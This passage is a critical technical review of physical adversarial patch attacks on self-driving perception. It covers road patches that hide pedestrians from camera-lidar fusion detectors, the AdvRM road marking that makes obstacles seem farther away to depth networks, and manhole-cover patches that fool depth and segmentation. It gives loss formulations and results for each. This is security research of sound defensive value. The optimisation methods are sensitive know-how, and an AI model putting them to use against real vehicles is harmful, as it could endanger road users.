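TransFusion, which had lost nothing to the road patch, fell the most of the six detectors here, from 0.655 to 0.070. BEVFusion-MIT fell the least, from 0.714 to 0.219. Object-sensitive detectors are therefore safer from patches on the road, but not safer in general. The 0.156 measures the detector's confidence in a single vehicle, whereas the 0.353 is an mAP.

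That vehicle was known in advance. When Zhu and colleagues made a new patch for every object in every frame, covering 10% of its box, TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2% to 46.5% and BEVFusion's from 68.5% to 29.1%. When they used one patch for a whole category, such as all cars, the scores fell only to 65.0% and 61.4%. The patches lost most of their effect on these fusion detectors when they could not be fitted to a particular object. The road patch also had to work on varied objects, but always in one familiar scene, and the traffic-light test does not show how much less effective it would be across many scenes.

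*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) complicates the ranking. The team digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, altered its colours and shape, and gave each detector the altered cone in the camera image and the original cone in the lidar data. DeepInteraction's mean score for the cone fell from 0.543 to 0.049, but BEVFusion-MIT's fell only from 0.443 to 0.372. When the team instead altered the lidar data and left the image clean, BEVFusion-MIT's score fell further, to 0.241. A detector that a road patch can disrupt may therefore still rely mainly on lidar for the object itself. The attack limited how far the cone's colours could change, whereas a patch has no such limit, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

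Methods that combine cameras with radar are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou (2026) tested five of them and found that moderate changes to the camera images caused severe errors in detection and depth estimation.

### A printed patch and borrowed lidar data

The paper's physical test used a printed patch placed on the road, away from the pedestrians it was meant to hide. According to the appendix, this was a scene-oriented attack on BEVFusion-PKU. Cheng and colleagues asked three volunteers to stand on a closed road in positions similar to those of pedestrians in a nuScenes scene, and photographed them with a smartphone on a tripod. They substituted these photographs for the front camera view in 30 dataset frames. They kept the other five camera views and the lidar data from the original recording, so the laser points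 came from different people on a different road.

The substitution itself barely changed the pedestrians' mean confidence score, which was 0.673 in the original images and 0.672 in the new photographs without a patch. With the patch on the road, the mean dropped to 0.217, and the scores for the three volunteers were all between 0.194 and 0.237. When the test was repeated in morning light, the score fell from 0.663 to 0.253.

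This is reasonable evidence that the pattern survives printing and photography and affects the detection of people it does not touch, even when the lidar data contain pedestrians in about the right places. It is much weaker evidence about an attack on a moving car, because the camera stood still, the volunteers held set positions, and no lidar scanned the patched scene.

### Simulation, distance and angle

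The team used the driving simulator CARLA, where they could record matching camera and lidar data. They optimised a patch for one intersection, again against BEVFusion-PKU, and tested it there with different pedestrians. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184. At four simulated times of day, the losses ranged from 53% to 66%. Because the pedestrians were new, this is clearer evidence of transfer across obstacles than the traffic-light clip. However, the detector performed poorly even without a patch. It had not been retrained on simulated images, and its score of 0.457 was less than half the 0.990 it achieved on real pedestrians in nuScenes.

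In the nuScenes clip, Cheng and colleagues varied the distance to a patch with three times the area of the original. From 7 to 9 m, BEVFusion-PKU lost between 59% and 71% of its mAP. At 9.5 m it lost 8.6%, and at 10 m only 0.3%. They suggest that the attack weakens because a more distant patch occupies fewer pixels, but on flat ground the patch would lose only about a sixth of its image area between 9 and 9.5 m, which seems too little to explain why the attack weakens so suddenly. They may have optimised a new patch for each distance. If so, the results show where a patch can work but not how one fixed patch would perform as a car approached it.

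The patch's effect varied widely between classes. With the patch at 8 m, average precision fell by 84% for vehicles and 49% for barriers. At 8.5 m, it fell by 3% for vehicles and 98% for barriers. When the patch was rotated on the ground by up to 15° in either direction, the overall loss stayed between 48% and 70%, but the loss for vehicles ranged from under 1% to 84%. The loss for pedestrians varied less, from 55% to 77%. A small number of objects, each either found or missed, could produce this pattern, so the figures for individual classes do not reliably predict results at another intersection.

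A patch attached to a vehicle worked from farther away. In a separate simulator test on DeepInteraction, the largest patch still reduced the score from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 m. The smallest, a quarter of its area, had almost no effect at that distance.

The road patch's short range limits when it could cause a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 9 m in about two-thirds of a second, and its detector would have had many chances to find a pedestrian before the car came that close. A collision is more plausible when a car has stopped at a crossing and is about to start, which is close to the scene that the team chose. They did not test whether a car would drive off, because no planner acted on the detections. Apollo and Autoware, the open-source driving systems they considered, ran separate detectors for each sensor and merged the results afterwards, so neither used the kind of fusion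 that the patch attacked.

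## Road markings that make obstacles look farther away

The road patch against BEVFusion made the detector miss pedestrians. Liu and colleagues instead tried to make any obstacle in the lane ahead look farther away in the depth map, using a patch that resembles a road marking. They named the attack Adversarial Road Marking (AdvRM) and describe it as the first attack on depth estimation to separate the patch from the obstacle.

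### Which pixels affect an obstacle's distance

The team first looked for the part of a street scene where a patch would have the most effect. They used a saliency map based on gradients. To make one, they chose a region of the image, such as the area occupied by a car, and averaged the network's predicted depth over it. They then calculated how strongly that average would respond to a slight change in each pixel of the whole image:

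$$S_j=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}}\left|\frac{\partial\,\bar{d}}{\partial x_{j,c}}\right|$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average predicted depth of the chosen region, and $x_{j,c}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at pixel $j$. If $S_j$ is large, the region's average predicted depth is sensitive to pixel $j$, even if that pixel lies outside the region.

Liu and colleagues made these maps for eight depth networks published between 2019 and early 2024. Three are convolutional (DepthHints, Monodepth2 and Manydepth), and the paper classes the other five as transformers (MiDaS, AdaBins, GLPN, Depth Anything and DPT). In every map, they found high values on the road near the chosen region, even when a gap separated the region from the road. They concluded that all eight networks "heavily rely" on the road when predicting an obstacle's depth.

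The maps alone don't support wording that strong. The paper prints maps for three of the networks and doesn't report how much of the total sensitivity lies on the road, on the obstacle or elsewhere. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a patch replaces the pixels completely. The sensitivity mask that Cheng and colleagues used on fusion detectors came closer to a real attack because it included an optimised pattern. For the depth networks, the attack itself is better evidence than the maps.

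### Moving the whole obstacle

As noted earlier, the team optimised each patch over random obstacles in a fixed scene. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o,\,p}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{visible}}\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the patch, $o$ is the obstacle and $p$ is its position in the image. The first loss falls as the obstacle's predicted distance rises. The second limits visible change in two ways: it keeps the patch looking like an ordinary marking, and it keeps the predicted depth of the road under the patch close to normal, since a hole or bump there would expose the attack. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

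The depth loss treats the obstacle's pixels unequally. If it treated them equally, the optimisation could raise the average depth by making one easily affected area, such as a pedestrian's legs, appear much farther away while the head and torso stayed at their true distance. The unmoved part might still make the car brake.

To avoid this, the program calculates the average rise in predicted depth across the obstacle's pixels and gives more weight to pixels below that average. Suppose the patch has raised the predicted depth of one half of a van by 200% and the other half by 20%. The average rise is 110%, so the optimisation now gains more by raising the predicted depth of the second half. The average changes as the patch improves, so the group of pixels with extra weight changes too. Pixels whose predicted depth has risen by less than 14% also get the extra weight, even if the average is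 lower.

Liu and colleagues wanted to find the largest effect the patch could have, so their loss rewards every further increase in the estimated distance and has no target distance.

### Results on composited street scenes

The main experiment used 100 street photographs from KITTI as backgrounds and 150 obstacle images from the web, divided among cars, pedestrians and roadblocks. The team used 90 of the obstacle images for optimisation and 60 for testing. For each test image, a program drew the patch in perspective on the lane ahead and pasted an obstacle at the patch's far edge, about 12 m from the camera. The patch was as wide as the lane and several metres long.

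The scores below are mean relative shift ratios, so a score of 1 means the predicted distance has doubled. The last column is 12 m multiplied by one plus the network's average score.

| Network | Pedestrians | Cars | Roadblocks | Average | 12 m becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | 1.319 | 0.941 | 1.108 | 1.123 | 25.5 m |
| Monodepth2 | 2.431 | 1.868 | 3.157 | 2.485 | 41.8 m |
| Manydepth | 0.977 | 0.583 | 1.211 | 0.924 | 23.1 m |
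| MiDaS | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 15.8 m |
| AdaBins | 2.151 | 1.008 | 2.334 | 1.831 | 34.0 m |
| GLPN | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 16.8 m |
| Depth Anything | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 18.0 m |
| DPT | 5.589 | 3.562 | 4.314 | 4.488 | 65.9 m |

The mean over the eight networks is 1.507. Since $12\times(1+1.507)\approx 30$, Liu and colleagues say that the attack makes an obstacle at 12 m appear to be at 30 m, and they repeat this in their conference slides. But the averages for individual networks range from 0.313 to 4.488, and only three exceed the mean. DPT has the highest average and contributes more than a third of the total. Without it, the mean would be 1.08. At the median of about 1.02, an obstacle at 12 m would appear to be at roughly 24 m, and on MiDaS it would appear less than 4 m farther away.

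The type of network does not explain this spread. The convolutional networks and the transformers both average about 1.51, but the transformers include the three least affected networks as well as the most affected one. The type of obstacle had a more consistent effect. On all eight networks, the apparent distance of cars changed less than that of pedestrians and roadblocks. This may be because a car fills more of the image, giving the network more evidence that the patch cannot alter, but the paper does not examine the reason.

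The attack raised predicted depth by at least 14% over an average of 83.3% of the obstacle's pixels on MiDaS and 99.9% on AdaBins and DPT. This suggests that the extra weight on lagging pixels had its intended effect, but Liu and colleagues did not run the attack without it. They also gave no error bars, and wrote in the conference's checklist that they did not think statistical significance was important in their experiments.

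The paper reports no test of a patch on any street but its own, so these results cover new obstacles only in known streets. The 12 m distance is also short. Liu and colleagues describe it as the stopping distance at 50 km/h, but a car at that speed covers 12 m in less than 0.9 seconds, which leaves a driver or planner hardly any time to react. To fool a car that would brake for an obstacle 30 or 40 m away, a patch would have to make it misjudge the distance at that range, which the main experiment did not include.

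### Reading the shifts as metres

The conversion from 12 m to 30 m needs more than the ratio. Liu and colleagues say that all eight networks output relative depth. If the output is simply the true distance $Z$ multiplied by an unknown constant $k$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{kZ'-kZ}{kZ}=\frac{Z'-Z}{Z}$$

Here $Z'$ is the distance implied by the prediction after the attack. The ratio gives a distance in metres if the network would have located the obstacle correctly without the patch.

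This is a reasonable assumption for DepthHints, Monodepth2 and Manydepth. They are the same three networks that Cheng and colleagues attacked in 2022, when they reported errors in metres. Some networks trained on mixed datasets, including MiDaS, leave an unknown offset as well as an unknown scale. If the output is $kZ+c$, the measured ratio becomes

$$\frac{k(Z'-Z)}{kZ+c}$$

and the offset $c$ does not cancel. Suppose $k=1$ and $c=12$. An obstacle that moves from 12 m to 30 m changes the output from 24 to 42, which gives a ratio of 0.75 instead of 1.5. A negative offset would exaggerate the shift. MiDaS-type networks also predict inverse depth, so a researcher has to convert their output before a larger number means a greater distance. Liu and colleagues do not describe such a conversion or calibrate the outputs against measured distances. The last column of the table is therefore a guide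 to what the ratios would mean under simple scaling, and comparisons between networks are uncertain for the same reason.

The threshold for counting a pixel as affected contains a separate error. Liu and colleagues chose a ratio of 1.14 of depth after the attack to depth before it, and say that this corresponds to an error of at least 2.7 m at 12 m. But 14% of 12 m is 1.68 m, and an error of 2.7 m would require a ratio of 1.225.

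The slip makes little difference for Monodepth2. The affected share, which the paper apparently reports for this network, falls only from 97.6% at a threshold of 1.14 to 96.5% at 1.3 and 88.7% at 1.5. The slip matters more for the networks whose depth estimates the attack shifted least. The average shift for cars was 0.240 on MiDaS and 0.245 on GLPN, or about 2.9 m each under simple scaling, just above the 2.7 m that the paper considers enough for a minor collision at 50 km/h. That collision claim is also an estimate, because the team did not simulate braking.

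### Why the road matters

To check that the road was a better position than its surroundings, Liu and colleagues also placed patches of similar size above the obstacle and to its right, like a roadside billboard. They ran this comparison only on Monodepth2.

| Obstacle | Patch above | Patch to the right | Patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.272 | 0.214 | 2.431 |
| Cars | 0.411 | 0.292 | 1.868 |
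| Roadblocks | 0.513 | 0.433 | 3.157 |

The road patch had about 4.5 to 11 times the effect of the others. This is much stronger evidence than the saliency maps provide that something about its position matters. But the road patch also met the obstacle's lower edge, so the result could come from the road in general or from the place where the obstacle touches it.

Liu and colleagues explain road dependence through perspective. In an image, a road's edges converge towards a vanishing point, showing how everything on or beside the road recedes. Because the road's actual width stays roughly constant, a network could compare an object with it to work out the object's true size, and then judge distance from how small the object appears.

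The ruler has an unexpected consequence. Let $W$ be the road's true width, $w$ its width in pixels where the obstacle stands, and $h$ the obstacle's height in pixels. The obstacle's true height is then $H=hW/w$. Put this into the usual formula for distance from apparent size, with focal length $f$, and

$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}=\frac{fW}{w}$$

The obstacle's apparent size has cancelled out. All the network would need is the width of the road at the obstacle's base.

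This affects how the explanation compares with the findings of van Dijk and de Croon. MonoDepth kept the same distance for a car when they shrank it without moving its contact point. The ICCV 2019 version of their paper also tests SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner, and none of the four networks responded to size alone, so they were not judging distance from the familiar size of a car. But a network using the ruler would also have kept the distance unchanged. Moving a car up the image also put it on a narrower part of the road, so that test doesn't separate the two explanations either.

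Another of their experiments does separate them. The researchers cropped the same photographs at different heights, shifting the contents up or down by as much as 30 pixels, roughly as if the camera had tilted by two or three degrees. The road under each car kept its width in pixels, so a network relying only on that width should have predicted the same distance, but the predictions changed. The networks detected the tilt but underestimated it. In uncropped KITTI images, MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved only about 0.6 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. Van Dijk and de Croon concluded that the networks rely mainly on an object's vertical position in the image and correct only partly for the camera's angle.

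On this account, road pixels matter largely because the network has to find where the obstacle meets the ground. A further test on MonoDepth supports this. The researchers pasted an artificial shape into 60 street scenes and varied the thickness and brightness of its lower edge. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the predicted distance was on average within 10% of the distance predicted for a realistic shape. With a white edge, the shape did not register as an obstacle, even though the edge contrasted with the road about as strongly. When the researchers added a dark shadow under the fridge and the dog that MonoDepth had missed, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

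An AdvRM patch ends where this contact edge begins, so it could shift the predicted distance by disturbing the contact cue. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but they moved the obstacle up to 20 pixels higher in the image, which opened a gap between it and the patch. On flat ground, a 20-pixel shift would put the obstacle perhaps 4 m farther down the road. As the gap grew, the effect weakened on MiDaS and Depth Anything but held up on GLPN. Disturbance at the contact edge may explain much of the effect on the first two networks, but it doesn't explain the effect on GLPN.

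The comparison is limited because van Dijk and de Croon tested four convolutional networks, none of which is among the eight in the AdvRM paper. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a blog post, repeats the experiments on a transformer, DPT-Hybrid. The transformer still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and it also used the object's size. It detected the fridge without a shadow and followed camera tilt more accurately. These differences may not come from its architecture, since it was also trained on more varied images. The DPT in the AdvRM paper may be a different model, because the paper cites DINOv2, a later family of image networks, for it.

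*GVDepth* (2024) presents a network designed to use vertical position explicitly. Its estimate from that cue became much less certain for a car whose contact with the ground was out of view. This fits the contact explanation, but it is weak evidence about networks that learn their own cues. *DepthCues* (2024) notes that recent analyses of depth networks had not examined whether or how the networks use such cues. The finding that a road patch works is therefore better supported than the explanation of why it works.

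### Compared with a patch on the obstacle

Liu and colleagues tested AdvRM alongside the 2022 obstacle-attached patch in the rerun described earlier. The share of affected pixels is again based on the 14% threshold.

| Scene | Attached patch: shift | Attached patch: pixels affected | Road patch: shift | Road patch: pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 1.019 | 88.7% | 1.868 | 96.9% |
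| Three pedestrians | 0.136 | 16.8% | 2.417 | 95.8% |

The road patch scored almost the same with three pedestrians as it did for pedestrians in the main results on Monodepth2, where it scored 2.431. Having a small group in the lane therefore weakened the attack very little, which is the paper's most direct evidence that one patch can affect several people at once.

The attached patch scores low partly because the score averages over all the pedestrians. If a patch makes only one of three pedestrians look farther away, only about a third of the pedestrian pixels can count as affected, even if it works perfectly on its wearer. The observed share was about half that, so the patch seems to have worked poorly on the wearer as well. The score still shows that the attached patch is poorly suited to a crowd, but it does not measure the danger to the wearer.

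The one-car comparison needs more care because the two patches may have differed greatly in size. The road patch covered a lane-wide area several metres long. Cheng and colleagues' patch covered only a ninth of a vehicle's rear in their main tests, and Liu and colleagues do not give the size they used when they reran the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute the older patch's lower score partly to its acting mainly on the area it covers, but this contradicts their own figure of 88.7% of the car's pixels.

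### Obstacle classes absent from the optimisation

New photographs of cars are an easy test for a patch optimised on cars. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues optimised each patch on one class of obstacle and tested it on all three. The next table shows the patches' average scores for each network, first on the class each patch was optimised for, then on the other two.

| Network | Same class | Other classes | Share kept |
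|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | 0.96 | 0.58 | 61% |
| Monodepth2 | 3.39 | 2.34 | 69% |
| Manydepth | 1.23 | 0.76 | 62% |
| MiDaS | 0.30 | 0.27 | 89% |
| AdaBins | 2.40 | 1.57 | 65% |
| GLPN | 0.67 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Depth Anything | 0.46 | 0.37 | 81% |
| DPT | 5.34 | 3.09 | 58% |

On seven of the networks, the patches kept more than half of their effect when used on obstacle classes they were not made for. On DepthHints and Manydepth, a patch made for roadblocks made cars look slightly farther away than a patch made for cars did. This is good evidence that the patches transfer across obstacles within scenes the attacker already knows.

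GLPN is the exception, because a patch made for pedestrians scored 1.188 on pedestrians but 0.057 on cars and -0.011 on roadblocks. Under simple scaling, an obstacle 12 m away would appear to be at about 26 m if it were a pedestrian, 12.7 m if it were a car and 11.9 m if it were a roadblock. This patch had almost no effect on two of the three classes tested, although the paper concludes from its full set of results that its patches can affect "whatever obstacles appear" in front of them.

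When a patch optimised on one obstacle class was tested on another, the average shift exceeded 14% in 45 of the 48 combinations of network, source class and test class. The three exceptions were all on GLPN. A patch optimised on all three classes together avoided this problem, scoring 0.649 for pedestrians, 0.245 for cars and 0.300 for roadblocks, but its effect on pedestrians was little more than half that of the specialised patch.

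Across the eight networks, patches made for one class averaged 1.84 on that class, and patches made for all three averaged 1.507. Covering more kinds of obstacle again weakened the attack, as the averaging in EoT would suggest, but only by about 18%. The attack could weaken further if a patch had to cover all traffic, because the tests included no cyclists or animals and nearly all of them put obstacles at the same distance.

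### A model car on a printed road

The physical test targeted Monodepth2 with a printed road, a printed patch and a model car, all at a scale of about 1:50. The camera's nearest and farthest positions were 6 cm apart, equivalent to 3 m on a real road. The patch raised the car's predicted distance in every frame, with an average shift of 1.088, compared with 1.868 for cars in the composited scenes on Monodepth2.

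The paper's abstract describes this as a result from "real-world scenarios", which overstates it. The test shows that the pattern can still work when printed and captured by a camera, and that the effect does not depend on one exact viewpoint. It leaves out most of what a moving car's camera would face, including changing daylight, vibration, worn tarmac and an approach over tens of metres. The printed scene also contained only one car, so the test could not show whether a single physical road patch works on different obstacles. The field test by Cheng and colleagues, with a patch on a real car in traffic lanes, is much stronger physical evidence, although for a patch attached to the obstacle.

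Working with digital images, Liu and colleagues randomly hid parts of the patch during optimisation, then tested it with pictures of leaves and plastic bags on top. They report that it remained effective. Using EoT to vary brightness, contrast and colour increased the shift on every network for which they report the comparison.

### Transfer between networks

Patches made for one network did not work on the others, even though all eight networks appear to respond to the road. Liu and colleagues optimised patches on networks such as DPT and tested them on networks whose gradients they had not used. The average shift was 0.009 for pedestrians, -0.023 for cars and -0.067 for roadblocks. With three established methods for improving transfer, including one that optimises a patch on several networks together, the shifts stayed between -0.064 and 0.011. At 12 m, these shifts would amount to less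 than a metre, often in the wrong direction for the attacker.

The saliency maps are compatible with the failed transfer. They show where a network is sensitive, but two networks can be sensitive to the same area and respond to different patterns in it. The paper's claim that AdvRM applies across depth models means that an attacker can repeat the optimisation for each model, which requires white-box access every time.

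An average near zero could hide some successes, because increases and decreases cancel. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead measured transfer by counting the attempts in which the depth error reached 14%. It took this threshold from the AdvRM paper and correctly gives it as 1.4 m for an obstacle 10 m away. A patch optimised on Monodepth2 made obstacles look farther away in 85.4% of attempts on that network, 18.7% on Manydepth, 25.3% on MiDaS and 6.2% on Depth Anything. Transfer was weak but not absent in these tests, though the patches sat on the obstacle, so the results do not show that a road patch would transfer equally well.

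### What has followed

*SwitchPatch* shares three authors with the AdvRM paper but neither reproduces nor directly extends that paper's road patch, because its outdoor depth test attached the patch to the obstacle. Its patch stays harmless until a visual trigger, such as coloured light, activates it. Jiang and colleagues list the road among the places where an attacker could put such a patch, but in this test they mounted it on the rear of a parked BMW. With the trigger, Monodepth2 placed the car too far away in 35.4% to 45.8% of attempts, depending on the distance.

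Other papers cite AdvRM in passing. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which studies damage to the camera's optics, describes it as related work and repeats the explanation that depth networks depend heavily on the road. *DepthVanish* (2025), which studies patches against stereo cameras, lists it among its references. No independent reproduction of AdvRM appears to have been published as of October 2026.

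Depth networks have changed considerably since then. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, describes a move towards foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied data, the latest on tens of millions of images. Of the eight networks in the AdvRM tests, the first version of Depth Anything, from early 2024, is the closest to this current type. The patch moved its predictions by about 50% on average, less than for most of the others, but it affected nearly all of the obstacle's pixels. The published work on AdvRM does not test whether a road patch would have a similar effect on Depth Anything's successors.

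## Manhole covers that disturb depth and road segmentation

AdvRM made real obstacles look farther away, which could make a car brake too late. In August 2024, Suryanto and colleagues tried to cause the opposite mistake with a patch that resembles a manhole cover. The patch makes empty road look like something close or impassable, so a car might stop or change its path for no reason.

The attack needs no obstacle, so it doesn't depend on the traffic. But it isn't obstacle-independent in quite the same sense as AdvRM, because it distorts perception of the road it lies on. The team did not measure whether the cover also changed the apparent distance of nearby vehicles or pedestrians.

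### One pattern against two networks

The attack targeted the depth network Monodepth2 and the segmentation network DDRNet. If a patch fooled only one of them, the other would still give the planning software correct information about the road.

Suryanto and colleagues gave each network its own loss and added the losses together. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,t}\big[-\alpha\log D-\beta_1\log(1-p_{\text{road}})-\beta_2\log p_{\text{obstacle}}\big]$$

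where $\delta$ is the patch, $s$ is the scene and $t$ stands for changes in the cover's position, orientation and lighting. The program calculates the three terms only at pixels inside the patch. $D$ is the disparity that Monodepth2 predicts, which is the inverse of depth, so the first term falls as the surface appears nearer. The second falls as DDRNet becomes less confident that the surface is road. The network could satisfy that term by choosing a harmless label, so the third rewards labels such as wall, pole, person or vehicle. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance. The full objective also keeps the pattern smooth and similar to a real cover.

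Both networks receive the same image, so each produces a gradient for every pixel of the patch. The optimisation follows the weighted sum of these gradients. This works well if one pattern can exploit weaknesses in both networks, and poorly if a change that increases one network's error reduces the other's.

### Placing the pattern through scene depth

During optimisation, the program has to draw the cover into each image as it would look on the road. Earlier attacks usually did this by stretching a flat picture into a four-sided shape. Suryanto and colleagues instead used the true depth of every pixel, which the CARLA simulator provides. For a pixel in column $u$ with depth $d$, the point it shows lies a distance

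$$X=\frac{(u-c_x)\,d}{f_x}$$

to the side of the camera and $d$ ahead of it, where $c_x$ is the image's centre column and $f_x$ is the focal length in pixels. These two distances give a position on the ground, and the program colours the pixel with whatever part of the pattern lies at that position.

On a perfectly flat road, depth mapping would produce the same picture as stretching the cover's image based on the camera's exact height and angle. When the road slopes or curves, depth mapping is more accurate because each pixel follows the actual surface. It is also more accurate than a random stretch, which can show the cover at an angle that no real road would produce.

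When the team replaced depth mapping with random stretches during optimisation, the depth error fell from 42% to 25% and segmentation success fell from 97% to 1%. But this comparison favours depth mapping, because the team also used it to draw the covers in the test images. The result shows that a patch must be optimised on the kinds of views used to test it, but not how much more closely depth mapping matches a real road than random stretching does. Rendering the cover as part of the scene in CARLA would have been a more independent test, but the team did not try this with the stretched version.

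Varying the cover's position during optimisation also mattered. A patch optimised at one fixed position produced a depth error of only 19% and a segmentation success rate of 27% at other positions.

### Results on simulated streets

The team collected 2,656 images from random positions in seven CARLA towns. They used 60% to optimise the patch and 20%, about 530, to test it. The paper does not mention reserving any town for testing, so the results may cover only new positions in the same towns.

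The depth error in the table is the average change in predicted depth across the patch, as a share of the depth predicted without the patch. Segmentation success is the share of patch pixels that DDRNet labelled as road before the attack and as something else afterwards. The affected areas are explained below the table.

| Pattern on the road | Depth error | Area affected in depth | Segmentation success | Area affected in segmentation |
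|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cover | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Artistic cover | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 depth patch | 35% | 162% | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 segmentation patch | 6% | 4% | 40% | 95% |
| Adversarial cover, depth loss only | 43% | 239% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial cover, segmentation losses only | 5% | 5% | 96% | 108% |
| Adversarial cover, all losses | 43% | 234% | 96% | 102% |

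The first three rows are the controls. Neither an unfamiliar design nor a busy pattern was enough to disturb the networks, so the effect comes from the optimisation. The 2020 patch is by Yamanaka and colleagues, and the 2022 patch by Nesti and colleagues. Suryanto and colleagues re-created both with the original code and attribute these patches' weaker results to optimisation that did not account for the different orientations of a manhole cover.

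The combined patch attacked both networks and did about as well on each task as a patch made for that task alone. The success rate for the obstacle labels was also 96%, so almost all the misread pixels received one of those labels.

Neither percentage is the share of drives in which the attack worked. If all the depth changes were towards the camera, a 43% error would make road that had appeared 2.5 m away seem about 1.4 m away. The 43% also isn't directly comparable with AdvRM's shift ratios. An attack that makes a surface appear closer can't shift it by more than 100%, because the surface can't appear nearer than zero metres, but an attack that makes an obstacle appear farther away has no such limit.

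### How far the errors spread

The team measured the area of affected depth predictions by counting the road pixels whose predicted depth changed by more than 25% and dividing by the number of pixels in the patch. The count includes the patch itself, so a score of 234% means that Monodepth2's depth predictions also changed by more than 25% over an area of road outside the cover at least 1.34 times the cover's size. The loss covered only pixels inside the patch, yet the affected region extended from the cover to the bottom of the image, including the road between the cover and the car.

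For segmentation, the same measure counts road pixels whose label changed. It was 102%, close to the 96% success rate inside the patch, so DDRNet's errors stayed almost entirely within the cover.

This difference could matter to a defence that compares the outputs of different tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work that looked for edges on which segmentation and depth disagreed. A joint attack might pass such a check if both networks' outputs contained the same false object. But in this attack the depth error covered more than twice the area of the segmentation error, so their edges would probably not match. Suryanto and colleagues did not test their manhole cover against such a check.

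### Distance and an approaching car

The depth error fell steadily from 48% to 25% as the team moved the cover farther from the camera. Segmentation success depended less on position, averaging 98% except near the edges of the tested area.

They then put the cover into the CARLA scene and recorded video from a car driving towards it. This test, which the paper calls a "physical simulation", took place entirely in software. The cover began to affect Monodepth2 at 2.4 m and DDRNet at 2.2 m. At its strongest, it caused a depth error of 45% over an area equal to 166% of the patch. The attack's success rate on segmentation peaked at 75%. The drop from 96% is larger than it seems, because the 96% is an average over many images and the 75% is the highest value during the approach.

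The short range is the attack's main weakness. A car at 30 km/h covers 2.4 m in less than 0.3 seconds, so it would reach the cover before it could brake. It might still brake suddenly on top of the cover, which could be dangerous with another car close behind. Stopping in front of the cover is more plausible at walking pace, for example in a queue or a car park.

### Other networks

The team repeated the attack on nine pairs of networks, matching each of three depth networks with each of three segmentation networks. The next table gives the range of results for each network across its three pairings.

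| Network | Task | Depth error or segmentation success | Affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Depth | 40–43% | 203–234% |
| DepthHints | Depth | 24–33% | 53–83% |
| Manydepth | Depth | 25–29% | 132–167% |
| DDRNet | Segmentation | 96–97% | 101–102% |
| PSPNet | Segmentation | 94% | 98–100% |
| ICNet | Segmentation | 99% | 265–313% |

The abstract's claim that the depth error covers more than twice the patch's area holds only for Monodepth2. On DepthHints, the affected area was smaller than the patch. On ICNet, segmentation errors also spread well beyond the cover, so the spread depends more on the network than on the task.

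These tests do not measure transfer across models, because Suryanto and colleagues optimised a new patch for every pair and published no test of a cover on networks whose gradients they had not used. The six networks date from 2017 to 2022 and include no newer type, such as a depth foundation model.

### From a wrong map to a stopped car

No planner acted on the false depth and labels, so the paper doesn't establish that the cover would stop a car. The team also didn't print a cover or put one on a real road.

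Later work on complete driving programs suggests that a different kind of patch can stop a car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three programs that use camera images to steer, accelerate and brake a simulated car in CARLA. A patch on a straight road stopped the car under all three. Random noise in the same place did not stop the car under the one program they tested it with.

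Attempts to steer the car were much less successful. The patches changed the direction that two of the networks predicted, but the rest of the software did not act on the change. Both programs had rules that checked the route against satellite positioning and could overrule the network. When Wong and colleagues switched off these rules in one program, its car left the lane. In the other, the controller that turns predictions into steering commands still kept the car on course.

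An error in one network may therefore never affect how the car drives, and this could also be true of the errors the manhole cover causes. The patches that stopped the cars are only indirect evidence about the cover. Wong and colleagues optimised them against the networks that produced the driving commands or planned path, not against a depth or segmentation network. They also switched off the simulator's lighting on the patches, which made the attack easier.

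### Attacks that cross between detection and depth

The manhole results include a small test of transfer between tasks. The cover optimised only for depth changed none of DDRNet's road labels, and the cover optimised only for segmentation changed the depth predictions about as little as an ordinary cover did. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) studied transfer between detection and depth, and found that it occurred.

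Their pattern is attached to a model of a car, which they represented as a cloud of small coloured 3D blobs. They adjusted the blobs so that images of the car from several directions would mislead the networks. One loss lowered the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present. The other moved the car's predicted distance towards a chosen target, up to about 10% nearer or farther.

To measure transfer between the tasks, Zhang and colleagues switched off one loss and recorded the damage to the other task. They used three detectors and three depth networks, giving nine pairs in each direction.

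| Optimised for | Measured on | Average damage | Weakest pair | Strongest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Depth | 17.1% | 6.6% (SSD to Monodepth2) | 33.7% (Mask R-CNN to Depth Anything) |
| Depth | Detection | 5.6% | 0.8% (Monodepth2 to Faster R-CNN) | 19.0% (DPT to SSD) |

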